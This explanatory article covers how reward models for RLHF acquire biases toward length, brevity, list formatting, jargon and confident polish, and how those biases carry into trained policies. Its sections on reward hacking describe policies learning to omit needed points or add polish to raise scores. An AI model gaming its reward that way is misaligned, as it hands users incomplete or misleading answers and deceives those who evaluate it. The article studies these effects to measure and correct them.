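# Biases in reward models and how they carry over into trained language models

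## What a reward model is and what counts as a bias in one

A reward model gives numerical scores to answers, and developers use those scores to train another model, called the policy. The policy is usually a large language model, a program that writes text one word fragment at a time. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers use reward models when they cannot write a rule for what makes an answer good. For example, a short program can check a sum, but not whether a reply to a worried patient is accurate and covers what the patient needs to know.

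The technique became widely known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and train a reward model on those preferences. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The reference policy is the language model as it was just before this last step.

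The reward model's score is an indirect measure of quality, and Lambert calls it "at best a proxy objective". If the scores systematically favour something else, such as brevity or a confident tone, the policy can learn that preference too. An answer that leaves out something the question needs may then score higher than a complete one. Calling this preference a bias implies a view of what quality is and which features of an answer contribute to it.

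### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models learn from comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. The annotator may be a person or, more cheaply, another language model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, notes that people often compare answers more easily and reliably than they can put a number on each. Training then searches for scores that would make the recorded choices likely. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer 1 has the score r₁ and answer 2 the score r₂, then

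P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and the probability climbs towards 1 as the gap grows.

Suppose a reward model gives a complete answer 2.0 and a partial answer 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts about an 82% chance that an annotator will pick the complete answer. If the annotator did pick it, the training loss (the negative logarithm of the predicted probability) is about 0.20. If the annotator picked the partial answer instead, the loss is about 1.70, and its gradient with respect to the gap is about four and a half times as large, with the opposite sign. Over many thousands of comparisons, training adjusts the scores so that their gaps fit the annotators' choices as closely as possible. This is logistic regression on differences in reward.

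The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 give the same 82 per cent, so a single score means nothing on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons not used in training, its calibration and the behaviour it produces downstream.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example in which a reward model scores a false answer slightly above a correct one. The question is why leaves change colour in autumn. The false answer has bold type, several paragraphs and an invented "autumn hormone", while the correct one is short and plain. FsfairX, an openly available reward model, scored the false answer −3.0312 and the correct one −3.0468. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap of 0.0156 means the false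 answer has only a 50.4 per cent probability of being preferred. A procedure that simply keeps the higher-scoring answer will still keep the false one.

### Rubrics and counted claims

Instead of a learned score of this sort, training can use a rubric reward, for which a grader (a language model prompted or trained to judge answers) checks an answer against a list of criteria, and a formula such as a weighted sum combines the verdicts into one number. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained policies this way on medical and scientific questions, partly because reward models trained on preferences tend to overfit to surface features such as length and formatting. A strong language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt based on a reference answer, and a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, graded the answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026),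 a survey of rubric methods, describes rubric rewards in open-ended tasks and as a supplement in fields like mathematics, where a program can already check the final result.

Developers can also score an answer by checking its individual claims. Software splits the answer into separate checkable statements, a grader compares each one with a chosen body of evidence, and code computes a score from the verdicts. A common choice is factual precision, the share of claims that the grader judges supported. An unsupported claim is one that the chosen evidence does not back, though it may still be true.

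The three kinds overlap. Rubric rewards and claim scores both depend on a grader, and developers commonly train the grader's underlying language model on human preferences too. A checklist can therefore have the same faults as the learned score it replaces.

### How the score reaches the policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which doesn't change the policy's weights. A developer samples N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, and a larger N makes it more likely that at least one answer has an undeservedly high score.

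Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, raising the probability of answers that score above some baseline and lowering the probability of the rest. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network to predict the expected score, uses that prediction as the baseline and limits how much each update can change the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt, 16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, and uses the group's average score as the baseline. If all 16 are equally good but the shorter ones score slightly higher, the training signal for that prompt comes entirely from the length bias. In its usual form, GRPO also divides each answer's difference from the average by the spread of scores within the group, which magnifies a small bias when nothing else separates the answers.

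Left to maximise the score alone, a policy can drift into text that no one would want but that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The objective, in the form used by Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, is to choose the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer the policy writes to it, R(x, y) is the answer's score, and E is the average over prompts and answers. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities over answers have moved from those of the reference policy π_ref, the policy as it was before this training. The objective rewards high scores and penalizes this movement, and a larger β makes the penalty stronger.

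The penalty slows all drift, whether towards better answers or towards answers that merely score better. It also makes the size of the scores matter because, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it. Doubling all scores changes nothing in best-of-N sampling, but in reinforcement learning it halves the effective penalty and, at the optimum, shifts the policy further towards high-scoring answers. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers the same way can therefore produce different policies.

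Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on a fixed set of pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and needs no scores during training. Its loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with the score r replaced by β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), which is high when the policy has become more likely than the reference policy to write that answer. Researchers can still use a reward model to choose the pairs. Shinoda and colleagues took five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, scored them all, and labelled the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. Each pair records which answer scored higher but not by how much, so a gap of 0.0156 and a gap of 5 produce the same training data.

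### Spurious features and counterfactual pairs

In this literature, a feature is any measurable property of an answer, such as its word count, its bullet points, the number of hedges, or how warmly it agrees with the user. Lamparth and colleagues formally define a feature as spurious if the answer's expected true quality does not depend on it when the prompt and all the answer's other features are held fixed. A reward model has a bias when its score still changes with a spurious feature.

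Write Q(x, y) for true quality and take two answers, y and y′, to the same prompt x that differ in one feature only. The claim that a reward has a bias towards that feature joins two statements about averages over many such pairs:

- Q(x, y′) − Q(x, y) is zero, so the change makes the answer neither better nor worse;
- R(x, y′) − R(x, y) is not zero, so the score changes anyway.

The definition applies equally to learned scores, rubric rewards and programmed scores. Whether a feature counts as a bias also depends on the answers being examined, because a feature can be uninformative in one set of answers and informative in another. Researchers who report a bias should therefore name their audit set, the fixed collection of answers on which they tested the reward model.

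Other features must be held fixed because the difference in average score between long and short answers also reflects any other ways in which the two groups differ. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with sentiment. If the negative texts in a collection also contain more typos, the difference in average score between positive and negative texts mixes the effect of sentiment with the effect of typos. A reward model that ignores sentiment could then seem strongly affected by it. *RATE* instead defines the effect of a feature causally, as the average change in score if one could switch the feature on or off and leave the rest of the answer unchanged.

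Two answers that differ in only one feature, such as length, form a counterfactual pair, and comparing their scores is the basic test for bias. Natural data rarely contain such pairs, so researchers ask a language model to write them ("make this longer and change nothing else"). Language models follow these requests imperfectly and also correct grammar and spelling.

Reber and colleagues deal with this by rewriting twice. They rewrite the original answer to flip the feature, rewrite the result to flip it back, and compare the two rewrites, which have both been tidied in the same way. To check the method, they chose a feature that should have no effect, whether a film review begins with a vowel, and added typos only to reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6 on FsfairX. Its first rewrite, which began with a consonant and had no typos, scored −5.6, so comparing it with the original would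 wrongly attribute a two-point penalty to the opening vowel. The second rewrite began with a vowel again, had no typos, and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites showed no penalty. Across the dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the simpler estimates drifted away from zero.

On several leading reward models, naive comparison gave much larger effects for length than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues suggest that what others had reported as length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement. However, their proof requires that the rewriter's incidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and that they add to the score independently of the feature under test. These assumptions are easy to believe for typos but seem less secure for length, since a model told to lengthen a text will often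 add facts and a model told to shorten one will often drop them, and those changes would not cancel.

### What else can move a score

A reward model can score an answer wrongly without being biased. Random error raises some scores and lowers others, and it averages out over many pairs. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) formalises a related fault, calling a reward model unstable on a pair if some edit that preserves meaning reverses its ranking of the two answers. One reversal shows that the model is fragile on that pair. Reversals are evidence of bias only when the same kind of edit shifts scores in the same direction across many prompts.

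Published error rates do not always separate bias from noise. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built counterfactual pairs for five features (length, list structure, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness) and reported a skew rate and a miscalibration rate for each. The skew rate is how often the model gives the higher score to the version with more of the feature. The miscalibration rate is how often the model's choice differs from that of a majority of three human annotators, on 100 pairs per feature. A model that chose at random would have a skew rate of 50 per cent and would disagree with people about half the time, whatever they preferred. High miscalibration alone can therefore result from noise, whereas a bias appears as a gap between the model's skew rate and how often people prefer the version with more of the feature.

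People need not choose each version half the time either, because users have legitimate preferences. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the list-formatted version 89.5 per cent of the time, but they disagreed with the human majority in only about 15 per cent of cases, the lowest figure among the five features. People mostly wanted the list too. A list may be easier to use in an answer about the benefits of exercise, for example, and in that case the format is part of the answer's quality.

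Agreement with annotators doesn't show that a reward model is unbiased, because annotators can have biases of their own. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the data behind all four of the reward models they studied. When only one of the two answers used list formatting, annotators chose that answer 65.5 per cent of the time. The structured answers may also have been more accurate or more thorough, since these were ordinary answers and not counterfactual pairs. Alternatively, a tidy layout may have made hurried annotators think well of the content. In that case, a reward model could reproduce its labels perfectly and still have a bias relative to quality.

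Experts also disagree. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Jafari Meimandi and colleagues in which three psychiatrists rated identical responses under a shared rubric. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues used interviews to trace the differences to incompatible clinical frameworks. Because these differences were consistent, more ratings from the same psychiatrists would not average them out.

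Every finding of bias thus depends on some standard of quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues use majority votes. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, use whether answers to mathematics and knowledge questions are correct. The same reward model could be biased by one standard and not by the other, even if both measurements are accurate.

A bias is a property of the score and exists before anyone trains a policy on it, whereas reward hacking happens during optimisation. Fein and colleagues describe reward hacking as optimisation of an imperfect proxy that leads to poor performance by the true measure. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this idea to checklists. Training optimises the policy to pass the rubric as the training grader applies it, which is not the same as meeting the aim that the rubric approximates.

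A bias in a reward model can lead to reward hacking but does not always do so. The reference policy may almost never write the kind of answer that the bias rewards, or the penalty for moving away from that policy may outweigh the gain in reward. A policy may also exploit a fault that no test of named features would have caught, such as a high score for some peculiar phrase. The carry-over of a bias is the change it causes in the trained model's behaviour. Counterfactual pairs do not measure carry-over, and Reber and colleagues say it is unclear how the sensitivities they find translate into a policy's behaviour.

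### Length, the awkward case

Length is harder to classify under this definition than any other common feature, because the right length depends on the request. A summary requested in fifty words has to be short, but a short answer to a request for every known side effect of a drug may be incomplete. For many other questions, extra words may be either padding or the content the user wanted.

Fein and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using school mathematics problems, where it hardly arises. For each problem, they generated a concise correct answer (171.1 words on average), a verbose correct answer (477.3 words) and an incorrect answer (183.9 words). They require a reward model to prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often in its short and long forms, but not to be indifferent to length in general. None of the five reward models they tested met this condition. An older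 one favoured the verbose versions, while several newer ones penalised them, so the direction of length bias varies between models.

A mathematics answer suits this design because the extra 300 words add nothing to the result, whereas extra words in an answer to an open-ended question usually add something. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate length with a pair of answers about exercise. The base answer says in ten words that exercise helps the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The lengthened version takes 41 words and also mentions jogging and cycling, thirty minutes a day, resistance training and the stress hormone cortisol. It is wordier and more pompous, but it also contains more information. A reward model that scored it higher might be responding to the length, the jargon or the added facts.

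Part of the trouble is that features of language do not vary freely, as Lamparth and colleagues observe. A very short answer has no room for many exclamation marks, so one cannot hold length fixed and vary their number at will. Similarly, a writer can rarely add much content to an answer without making it longer, though a longer answer does not always contain more content.

A usable test for length bias has to separate padding from completeness. To isolate padding, it can compare an answer with a longer version that only repeats its content. Any consistent difference in score between them is a bias. To check whether the model rewards completeness, the test can replace a needed point with filler of the same length and compare the scores. Cutting the point without replacing it changes both length and completeness, so a lower score for the shorter answer may be correct.

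Lamparth and colleagues reach a compatible view on theoretical grounds. In their account, length contributes directly to quality, through comprehensiveness, and also correlates with hedging, flattery and other features. Because of the direct contribution, their definition will generally class length as relevant rather than spurious. They accept this as the cautious choice, even though it misses some real cases of bias.

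### Why preference data cannot settle the matter

One might hope that enough comparisons would reveal which features matter. A small example shows why they may not. Suppose that in every recorded comparison the complete answer is also the long one, and that annotators choose it 88 per cent of the time. A reward that gives 2 points for completeness and none for length explains this perfectly, since σ(2) is about 0.88. So does a reward that gives 2 points for length and none for completeness, and so does one that gives a point for each. No number of further comparisons of the same kind will separate the three. They part ways when the policy begins to write answers unlike those in the data:

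| Answer | Reward for completeness only | Reward for length only | Reward for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and long | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Complete and short | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Partial and padded | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Partial and short | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much comparisons can determine about a reward function in the best case. It assumes unlimited comparisons and an annotator whose errors follow a known pattern, with mistakes more likely when two options are close in value. This is the Bradley-Terry assumption in a more general setting. The frequency of errors then shows how large the differences in reward are. An annotator who never erred would be less informative, because their choices would show only the order of the options.

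Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, comparisons between single answers to a prompt determine each answer's score up to a constant added to every score for that prompt. This constant is harmless because it never changes which answer wins. But the result requires comparisons that cover every kind of answer and annotators who behave as the formula assumes. Skalse and colleagues themselves warn that such assumptions are unlikely to hold exactly.

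Annotators depart from the formula in ways that the labels do not record. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models a person who pays limited attention to a comparison and otherwise falls back on a default, such as choosing the longer or neater answer. The paper proves that, for any candidate reward, some combination of attention and defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly. A larger reward model, more comparisons or a statistical prior over rewards cannot by itself recover what people would choose on reflection.

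*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that pairwise choices are not enough to determine both an average score for each answer and the spread around it, which represents uncertainty. Labels on single answers, stating how likely each is to clear two fixed quality thresholds, make it possible to determine both. These labels correct the scale of the scores, but they don't show whether an answer cleared a threshold because of its content or its presentation.

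Experiments in robotics suggest the same thing. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) trained reward models for simulated robot arms on 200 to 2,000 comparisons. The standard models improved slightly and then stopped improving, which the paper attributes to extra comparisons reinforcing their reliance on spurious features. A model that also received the annotators' stated reasons for their choices kept improving as the data grew. This result may not fully transfer to written answers, but a stated reason does identify which difference between the two options the annotator was responding to, information that the choice alone lacks.

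## When reward models prefer short answers to complete ones

For several years, the usual complaint about reward models was that they favoured long answers. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, credit Singhal and colleagues (2024) with showing that reward scores correlate strongly with text length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trace the bias to human raters, who disproportionately favour longer outputs. They cite papers on the unevenness of such ratings going back to Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 work on training models to summarise.

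The old bias toward long answers still appears when researchers train a reward model on ordinary preference data without correcting for length. Zhao and colleagues trained one from Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, on 30,000 comparisons from a public dataset. On new comparisons, it agreed with the human choice 80.7 per cent of the time when people had chosen the longer answer, but only 56.9 per cent when they had chosen the shorter one. A second reward model, trained from Gemma 2 9B, agreed with 47.6 per cent of the choices for the shorter answer, slightly worse than chance.

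A longer answer may also be a better one, so Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, tried to change the length of answers without changing their content. They took comparisons in which the preferred answer was the longer one, had GPT-4o mini rewrite the answers to other lengths with the same meaning, and scored the results. In 47.4 per cent of 49,861 pairs, most of the rewrites reversed the reward model's preference. An unstable reward model would also produce some reversals, so this figure probably overstates the length bias.

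According to Fein and colleagues, the makers of several recent reward models curated their training data to eliminate the preference for verbose answers. When Fein and colleagues tested those models on school mathematics, they found that the models were biased toward short answers instead.

### The mathematics test

The questions come from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, attempted each question 100 times, and Fein and colleagues sampled one correct and one incorrect attempt. They then told the same model to rewrite the correct solution to be at least two to three times longer, with more explanation and context but the same final answer. The longer versions averaged 477 words, while the original correct and incorrect attempts averaged fewer than 200.

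Five reward models scored the answers. The oldest, from 2023, uses DeBERTa, an earlier kind of language model. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, and the fifth comes from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). The table gives the share of problems on which each model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins | Change, in points |
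|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

DeBERTa could not tell correct answers from wrong ones when they were similar in length. Its score of 83.7 per cent in the second column therefore reflects a preference for longer answers rather than mathematical skill, and it would presumably have favoured a verbose wrong answer too.

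The four newer models usually scored the correct answer above the wrong one, but did so less often when the correct answer was long. The AllenAI model preferred a concise wrong answer to a verbose correct one on 43.8 per cent of problems. Its accuracy was 25 points lower than when the correct answer was also concise. Both columns cover the same problems, so on at least a quarter of them the model scored the concise correct answer above the wrong one but the verbose correct answer below it.

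All of the newer models stayed above 50 per cent, so none favoured the wrong answer as a rule. The design leaves some doubt about the cause of the drop. The verbose answers are rewrites, while the other two kinds are first attempts, so the comparison picks up whatever else rewriting changes. A penalty for some pattern in the rewriting model's output would look the same as a penalty for length. Reber and colleagues designed their double rewrite to remove this problem.

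### The same models reward length elsewhere

Fein and colleagues also ran the same five models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that covers factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and other areas. There, all five tended to give longer answers higher scores. The rank correlation between length and score was 0.267 for Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the benchmark's public ranking at the time, and 0.369 for the AllenAI model, which had penalised verbosity most in the mathematics test.

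They also took 64 answers to each prompt, all sampled from one small Llama model, computed the correlation for each prompt, and averaged the results. They did this separately for AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and for GSM8K.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2, all prompts pooled | AlpacaEval, within prompts | GSM8K, within prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |
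| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |

Only DeBERTa and Skywork-Llama-8B have positive correlations in all three columns, and Skywork-Llama-8B's GSM8K correlation is close to zero. The AllenAI model's correlation is clearly positive on RewardBench 2, slightly negative on AlpacaEval and close to zero on GSM8K solutions that vary naturally in length, although it heavily penalised GSM8K solutions that were deliberately lengthened.

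Pooling answers across prompts explains part of the disagreement. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, scores for different prompts have no common zero, so a pooled correlation between length and score can be positive just because the prompts that call for long answers happen to have high scores. Best-of-N sampling and GRPO compare answers to the same prompt, so the within-prompt figures are more relevant to training.

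The bias also depends on how long the answers are. Zhao and colleagues fitted a curve of score against length for a reward model they had trained without correction. The score rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens (word fragments), then flattened, and in some cases dipped slightly. If other reward models behave similarly, they will strongly favour longer answers when the answers are very short, but may show no bias or favour shorter ones when the answers run to several hundred words.

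The remaining reason is what the extra words contain: padding in the rewritten solutions, but possibly needed content in an ordinary longer answer.

### Verbose, concise, complete and partial

Suppose someone asks what to do when a carbon monoxide alarm goes off, and the answer needs three points: get everyone out, call the emergency services, and stay out until they say it is safe. Here are three possible answers.

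- **Verbose and complete (61 words):** "A carbon monoxide alarm is an important safety device, and you are right to take it seriously. The first thing to do is to get everyone outside. Once everyone is outside, the next thing to do is to call the emergency services from there. After you have called them, it is important to stay out until they say it is safe."
- **Concise and complete (18 words):** "Get everyone outside, call the emergency services from there, and stay out until they say it is safe."
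- **Concise and partial (10 words):** "Get everyone outside and call the emergency services from there."

The first two answers give the same instructions, one in more words than the other. The last two have no padding, but someone who followed the partial answer might go back into a house full of gas.

Suppose a reward model gave one point for each needed instruction and subtracted a fixed amount for each word. Real reward models do not compute scores this way, but the arithmetic shows how a reward for completeness and a penalty for length combine.

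| Answer | Penalty of 0.01 a word | Penalty of 0.05 a word | Penalty of 0.15 a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose and complete | 2.39 | −0.05 | −6.15 |
| Concise and complete | 2.82 | 2.10 | 0.30 |
| Concise and partial | 1.90 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

With the smallest penalty, both complete answers beat the partial one. At 0.05 points per word, the partial answer beats the verbose complete answer but still loses to the concise one. At 0.15, it beats both. The partial answer overtakes the verbose one when the penalty passes 1/51 of a point per word (about 0.02), because the verbose answer is 51 words longer. It overtakes the concise one when the penalty passes 1/8 (0.125), because including the third instruction concisely takes eight more words.

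The same reward model can also show a length bias of either sign in this example, depending on which answers it scores. Padding always lowers the score because each word subtracts 0.05 points, so length and score correlate negatively across answers that differ only in padding. A needed instruction of eight words adds 1 point and subtracts 0.4, a net gain of 0.6, so the correlation is positive across unpadded answers that differ in how many needed instructions they contain. RewardBench 2 may contain more variation of this second kind, although its answers also differ in many other ways.

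Fein and colleagues' experiment matches the comparison between the verbose complete answer and the concise complete one. It contains no partial answers, because even its incorrect solutions are finished attempts with wrong results. It is therefore only indirect evidence that reward models favour partial answers. If brevity can sometimes outweigh an arithmetical error, it could plausibly outweigh an omission. But a reward model may penalise errors and omissions by different amounts, and the experiment measures only the penalty for errors.

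### Does penalising length cost completeness?

Some would say that the extra step is unnecessary, because any penalty on length must fall on complete answers. The argument runs as follows.

1. A complete answer makes every point the question needs, and a partial answer leaves out at least one.
2. Each point takes some words to make.
3. A complete answer is therefore longer than a partial one.
4. A length penalty takes more from the score of a longer answer.
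5. The penalty therefore favours the partial answer, and a policy trained under it will leave out needed points.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, and the fourth is true by definition. The third holds only if the two answers are equally concise, since a padded partial answer can be longer than a concise complete one. The fifth step needs a further premise about the size of the penalty. In the alarm example, every penalty narrows the score gap between the concise complete answer and the partial one, but only a penalty above 0.125 per word reverses their order. Below that level, a policy can raise its score by cutting padding but not by cutting the last instruction.

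One reply to the argument is that the amount of information in an answer can vary independently of its length. Fein and colleagues take from *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2025) the view that length bias is best understood by separating how desirable an answer is from how densely it presents information. Hu and colleagues also propose an evaluation that only compares answers within the same length interval, so that a large difference in length cannot decide the result.

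Kim and colleagues' work supports the reply in practice. From a sample of 50,000 comparisons, they generated about 470,000 pairs that vary an answer's wording and length while keeping its meaning, and about as many that change the content while keeping the length roughly constant. A second model checked whether each rewrite had preserved the intended feature. The length control is coarse. Two answers count as equally long if they fall into the same one of five length bands, so a rewrite could lose a short but important instruction and still count as the same length. Still, the pairs show that a language model can often shorten text without changing what it says. A policy trained with Kim and colleagues' corrected reward model wrote answers about 45 per cent shorter than one trained with the uncorrected version, and won more comparisons against a fixed opponent.

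However, a reward for information per word would favour the concise partial answer about the alarm, which makes one point every five words, over the concise complete answer, which makes one every six. It would encourage a policy to drop whichever needed point takes the most words to explain, and in many answers that will be a qualification or an exception. Rewards based on checking claims can have a similar effect without measuring length. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) points out that a strict reward of this kind penalises unsupported content but not missing content.

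### When a correction goes too far

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that corrections for length bias have damaged reward models by treating every request alike. A uniform correction suppresses length both in answers to questions that need a detailed explanation, which they call length-sensitive, and in answers to those that need only a direct reply, which they call length-neutral.

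They trained reward models on WebGPT, a dataset of human comparisons between answers to open-ended questions, and measured how often each model disagreed with the human choice. The uncorrected model failed on 19 per cent of length-sensitive comparisons and 64 per cent of length-neutral ones. They then tried two existing corrections, one that changes the training data and one that changes the design of the reward model:

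| Reward model | Correlation of score with length | Failures, length-sensitive | Failures, length-neutral | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.51 | 19% | 64% | 62% |
| Changed training data | −0.11 | 44% | 37% | 59% |
| Changed design | −0.07 | 45% | 39% | 58% |

Both corrections brought the correlation close to zero or slightly below it. They reduced failures on one group of comparisons but more than doubled them on the other, so overall accuracy fell. Bu and colleagues call this overcorrection.

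Zhao and colleagues interpret a similar loss of accuracy as a sign of success. They point out that a model that ranked answers by length alone would be right every time people chose the longer answer, even though it ignored their content. Any correction that removes this shortcut will lose accuracy on those comparisons. Their own method barely changed overall accuracy, but lowered it from 80.7 to 73.6 per cent where people had preferred the longer answer and raised it from 56.9 to 65.7 per cent where they had preferred the shorter one.

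This objection also applies to Bu and colleagues' figures, because they divided their data by which of the two answers was longer, and some movement of errors from one group to the other follows from that split. The disagreement is about why people chose the longer answers. The correction removed something useful if those answers covered more of what the question needed and people chose them for that reason, but it removed an error if people were impressed by length. The recorded choices fit either explanation, and both are probably true of some comparisons. Zhao and colleagues concede that thorough answers with supporting evidence often earn higher ratings than brief, vague ones, and they leave open whether the correct correlation between length and preference is zero.

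Bu and colleagues' results for trained policies strengthen the worry about overcorrection. The policy trained with the changed-data reward model wrote answers averaging 125 in length, compared with 261 for the policy trained with the uncorrected one and 198 before reinforcement learning. When GPT-4o compared the two trained policies' answers to length-sensitive questions, the policy with the shorter answers won 20 per cent of comparisons and lost 56 per cent, with the rest tied. On length-neutral questions the results were nearly even, with 30 per cent won and 34 per cent lost.

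One would expect that pattern if the shorter answers left out things that the length-sensitive questions needed. But it doesn't establish that they did, because GPT-4o judged which answer was better overall and did not count missing points. Language models used as judges can also favor longer answers, which would make the shorter ones lose even if they were complete.

### Removing a needed point and rescoring

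A more direct test would take a complete answer, remove something the question needs, and measure how far the score falls. In the alarm example, this would measure how much the reward model credits the third instruction, minus any penalty for the eight words that express it. Several experiments come close to this test but don't quite measure that drop in score.

Xu and colleagues tested reward models that estimate whether a mathematical solution is correct. They sampled 32 solutions for each question, then rescored them after removing the first half of the steps, the second half, or everything except the final answer. Removing all the steps changed the scores most, and removing the second half often changed them more than removing the first. Deleting the question generally had the smallest effect, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence that these models judge a solution's coherence more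 than its relation to the problem.

These results show that deleting steps changes the score, but not whether it rises or falls, because Xu and colleagues report the absolute difference between the two scores. They also measured how deletion affects best-of-N selection. Without selection, their language model averaged 64.4 per cent across four benchmarks. Choosing the best of 16 solutions with one of the reward models raised this to 66.5 per cent, and hiding the first half of every solution from the reward model reduced it to 65.5 per cent. About half the benefit of selection remained, so the reward model could still rank solutions to some extent from their second halves. This differs from choosing between a complete solution and a partial one, because every candidate was missing its first half.

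Kim and colleagues created several kinds of edits, one of which removes detail from an answer while keeping its length about the same. This separates the effect of missing content from the effect of shorter length. They used the edits to train reward models to score the original answer above the degraded version. They do not report in the main text how an existing reward model's score changes when an answer loses detail in this way.

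A deletion test has to remove a point from inside the answer and leave the rest as a finished text, because standard reward models are unreliable at scoring answers that stop halfway. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested seven of these models on pairs of answers in which people or an automated judge had preferred one. The models picked the preferred answer 48 to 60 per cent of the time at the midpoint, compared with 84 to 94 per cent at the end. Developers train such models only on the score at the end, so their scores at earlier positions are mostly noise. The partial answers that a policy produces also have a proper ending, and the reader may have no sign that anything is missing.

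## When reward models prefer polish and confidence to substance

A long, tidy answer can leave out something the question needs. Polish means the features of presentation that make an answer look good before anyone checks its content: headings and lists, bold text, technical vocabulary, fluent general statements and an assured tone. Each is useful in some cases. A numbered list helps someone carry out steps in order, and bold type helps when it marks the one warning a reader must not miss. Technical terms are often clearest for a specialist, general statements suit a reader who wants an overview, and an assured tone is right when the evidence is strong. These features become a problem when a reward model gives credit for them whether or not they help the reader, or so much credit that they outweigh a mistake or an omission.

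### Five features, tested separately

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how reward models respond to length, list structure, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. They tested four reward models, all trained on the Skywork data, a public collection of comparisons. Each feature had its own 100 questions. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each flattery question expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" Most of the vagueness questions asked about research on language processing, where a reader needs specifics.

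GPT-4o wrote the answers and both of the rewrites that Reber and colleagues' method requires. For each feature, the skew rate is how often the reward model prefers the version with more of that feature, and the miscalibration rate is how often the model disagrees with the majority of three annotators.

Suppose a reward model chooses the version with more jargon in 60 of 100 pairs and people choose it in 30. The model and people then disagree on at least 30 pairs and at most 90, or on about 54 if their choices are unrelated. The same 30-point gap in how often they choose jargon can therefore occur with very different miscalibration rates.

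| Feature | Reward models chose the version with more of it | People chose that version | Reward models disagreed with the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often | About 15% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | Over 50% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Under 50% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Flattery | Somewhat less often than people | About 50% | About 41% |

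Reward models picked the version with more jargon 47.5 per cent of the time, while people picked it in only about a fifth of pairs, so a rate that looks neutral on its own is well above the human baseline. If the two sets of choices were unrelated, they would differ on about 48 per cent of pairs, so a disagreement rate above 50 per cent gives no sign that the models' choices matched people's judgement more often than chance.

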